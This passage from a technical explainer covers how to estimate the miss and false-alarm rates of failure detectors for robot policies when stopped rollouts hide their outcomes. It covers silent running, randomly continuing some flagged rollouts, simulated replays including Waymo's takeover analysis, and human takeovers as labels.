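A similar bias arises when a builder wants to bound misses but has recorded only the failures that the old threshold missed, all of which scored below it. In the earlier bell-curve example, where failures score two standard deviations above successes, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 36% of failures. If the builder sets a new threshold to miss 5% of these, it will miss only 1.8% of all failures (5% of 36%). It will also flag about 54% of successes, whereas a threshold that missed 5% of all failures would flag 36%. Resetting the threshold the same way again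 would raise the share of successes flagged to about 87%.

This error at least favours safety, but training a new detector on the same failures does not. The training set would contain no examples of the failures the old detector caught, so the new detector might not recognise them.

### Running the detector silently

A detector can compute and store its scores without stopping the robot. Every rollout then finishes, and the builder can calculate the rates of missed failures and false alarms at any threshold. Landeg and Tambe did this for the VLA π0.5 on 2,772 simulated rollouts held out from training, 135 of which failed. At their operating threshold, the detector caught 80% of the failures and flagged 2.0% of the successes. At a lower threshold, it caught 96% and flagged 6.1%.

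The silent test has to treat the scores the same way live operation does. Landeg and Tambe scored only a sample of frames from each rollout in the silent test, but their live detector checked every new action chunk and so had more chances to raise an alarm. This may be why their live results look so different. With Backtrack on, only one of 10,000 π0.5 rollouts failed without an alarm. Without it, about 3% failed, or roughly 300 in 10,000. That suggests a miss rate of about 0.3%, compared with 20% in the silent test.

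This comparison works because a detector changes nothing before its first alarm. The rate of failures without an alarm is therefore the same whether or not alarms lead to action, and a separate group of rollouts without a detector gives the total failure rate. For the smaller policy SmolVLA on long tasks, 23 of 2,500 rollouts (0.9%) failed without an alarm, and 39% failed in the group without the detector, so the detector missed about 2.4% of failures. It flagged 42.6% of the rollouts, which implies false alarms on about 7% of those that would have succeeded.

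Silent running also lets failing rollouts reach the time limit, which can make a poor detector look good, as with the cumulative scores that Römer and colleagues tested. In *RESCUE*, a study of robot monitors by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), all 262 failed rollouts ran out of time, and a score that only counted steps separated them perfectly from the successes. For a monitor that measures the time since the gripper last moved appreciably, the AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers used only an early part of each rollout. The early detection rate avoids this problem.

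A detector that runs silently doesn't stop the robot, so it prevents no failures. A towel-folding robot can run this way for weeks, and a simulated robot can do so indefinitely. For a robot that serves hot tea, the factory would need another safeguard, such as filling the cups with lukewarm water. Having a person ready to step in makes the trial safer, but each intervention again hides whether the robot would have failed.

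### Letting a random share of flagged rollouts continue

The unflagged rollouts finish anyway, so only the flagged ones need testing. The factory can let a random share of them run on. Suppose the software lets six of the 60 flagged rollouts continue, and three of the six fail. The best estimate is that half of all 60 would have failed. With $u$ missed failures, $A$ alarms and $y$ failures among $c$ continued rollouts, the estimated miss rate is

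$$\hat m = \frac{u}{u + A\,y/c} = \frac{4}{4 + 60 \times 3/6} = \frac{4}{34} \approx 12\%.$$

This is the same correction as in the cancer example, applied to the flagged group instead of the unflagged one. Each flagged rollout that is allowed to continue counts as ten flagged rollouts.

The estimate is very uncertain. With three failures in six, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 12% to 88%, so between 7 and 53 of the 60 stopped rollouts might have failed if they had continued. The miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 36%, and chance variation in the four missed failures widens the range further. If 30 flagged rollouts had continued and 15 had failed, the range would shrink to roughly 9% to 18%, but the factory would have let 15 failures happen instead of three.

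Cronin and Vickers show that such corrections can be unreliable when counts are small. In their example, the corrected detection rate rises from 77% to 87% if doctors find one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had their disease status checked. The corrected AUROC was right on average, at about 0.75, but most individual studies gave values between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people in which doctors check everyone.

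Chance alone must decide which flagged rollouts continue. Cronin and Vickers explain that the standard correction assumes only the test result influenced who had a biopsy. If an operator watches the camera image and lets only harmless-looking rollouts continue, a smaller share of them will fail than of the whole flagged group. The correction will then underestimate the number of real alarms and overestimate the miss rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two general conditions. Given the recorded information, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every case must have some chance of selection. Unrecorded "soft information", such as an impression from an interview, can violate the first condition, and stopping every flagged rollout violates the second.

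Some rollouts will be too dangerous to continue, and the builder can then only put limits on how many of them would have failed. Suppose 20 of the 60 alarms happened near a person, so the robot always stopped. The builder lets a random sample of the other 40 continue and estimates from it that half of the 40, or 20, would have failed. Between 0 and 20 of the rollouts near a person would also have failed. With the 4 failures that raised no alarm, the total is between 24 and 44, and the miss rate is between 9% and 17%, before allowing for chance.

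*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses the differences between human decision-makers instead of a deliberate experiment. A factory could do something similar if it had two identical robot cells with different thresholds. The cell with the higher threshold would complete some rollouts that the other cell would have stopped, and their outcomes would show whether the extra stops at the lower threshold were catching failures. The outcomes of rollouts that score above both thresholds would remain unknown.

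Randomly letting some flagged rollouts continue also solves the recalibration problem. If one in ten continues, the builder can give each one that succeeds a weight of ten in the next calibration set, so that high-scoring successes keep their proper share.

### Replaying stopped rollouts in simulation

In a simulator, a stopped rollout can start again from the moment of the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this with two VLAs on altered and unaltered versions of standard simulated tasks:

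1. They ran each rollout normally and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps.
2. They restored a saved state and continued from it, either with the policy alone or with a scripted recovery movement first.
3. They repeated this at least four times per saved state with small random changes to the arm's movements, and up to 16 times if the result was close to the limit they had set.
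4. They counted how often the continuations succeeded before the original time limit.

They ran 128,340 continuations from 1,562 rollouts. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved states under identical conditions, and the joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. But a stricter test revealed an error in how they had reproduced camera noise, which they corrected before rerunning the affected cases.

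Replaying from a saved state estimates the chance of success from that state. For one policy on the altered tasks, 52 of the 66 failed rollouts had no saved state from which the policy had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding by itself. In the other 14, the last such state typically came at step 44 of 220, and an alarm before then would have stopped a robot that still had a fair chance of finishing. With the scripted recovery, 33 of the 66 failures had a state with at least an even chance of success, so an alarm that triggers a recovery movement can be useful in cases where only predicting failure is not.

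The researchers also calculated whether stopping was worthwhile, assuming that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful rollout. The same policy failed in about 14% of rollouts. At that failure rate, even a detector that recognised every failure at once would need a false-alarm rate below about 3% for its early stops to save more than its unnecessary resets cost. The monitor based on gripper movement had a target false-alarm rate of 5% and an actual rate of 7%, and it increased the cost per completed task. These results depend on the assumed costs, and the study did not use a physical robot.

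Nobody can restore a physical scene exactly, since the nut may have rolled under the table. Developers of driverless cars rebuild the situation in software instead. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board, plus 65,000 miles without one. After an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done:

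1. The simulation started with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and ran the same software version on the recorded sensor data.
2. It checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If the paths overlapped, a model of human reactions replaced the recorded behaviour of the other road user, for example by making a following driver brake.
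4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated how severe the collision would have been.

The third step matters because other people react to the car. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never had to brake, so replaying that driver's recorded path in a simulation without the takeover would produce a collision that probably would not have happened.

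Waymo's simulation found no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 that really happened, so a report that ignored takeovers would have left out most of the 47. Counting every takeover as a prevented collision would also have been wrong, almost every time. However, only a tiny share of takeovers had anything to do with safety. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive". Their reaction models gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they notice danger.

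Learned simulators add another source of error. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested networks that generate video of what a car's camera would record after a given manoeuvre. In one recorded drive, a red car came out of a side street. When the researchers gave a network only the start of the recording and asked for the same drive with more acceleration, the red car was missing from the video. An exact rerun in an ordinary simulator showed that it would still have appeared. The network had generated a plausible drive, but not the recorded drive with only the acceleration changed.

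Zhang and colleagues improved the predictions by also using what the camera recorded afterwards. A robot builder could do the same with recordings made after the alarm. If the person who took over found the nut loose in the gripper, the replay should start with a loose nut. Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that the surroundings develop in the same way whatever the car does, which is reasonable for about a second of traffic but not for an object the robot is holding.

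### Human takeovers as failure labels

Several robot-learning methods use a person's decision to step in as a label. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) treats the actions just before a takeover as low quality and gives them less weight in training. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) trains a failure detector on these moments and keeps updating it during use, so the robot does not have to fail first. This avoids much of the harm of collecting failures, but the detector learns when people expected a failure. *MILE* (2025) likewise models operators as stepping in when they predict the robot may fail.

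A human supervisor can misjudge when to step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, though a stalled robot may still recover. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of how good each action was.

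Labels that record when a person stopped the robot are useful for training, but they change what a guarantee means. In the quadcopter study by Feldman and colleagues, the observer could stop a flight before a collision was certain, so the bound on misses describes agreement with that observer. A more cautious observer would produce a different threshold and more alarms. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) also measures agreement with a human supervisor, because it compares its detectors with the moments when the supervisor intervened.

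Experts can also judge stopped rollouts afterwards. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This is justified for training if the experts agree because of their expertise, but they may also agree because they share a mistaken belief.

Several reviewers could watch each stopped rollout up to the alarm, without seeing the detector's score. Suppose they agree that 25 of the 60 would have failed and 20 would have succeeded, but disagree about the other 15. If the judgements they agree on are right, the miss rate lies between 4/44 (9%) and 4/29 (14%). The factory can test the reviewers by mixing in recordings of flagged rollouts that it allowed to continue, cut off at the alarm. If the reviewers predict those known outcomes poorly, their agreement about the stopped rollouts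 is weak evidence.
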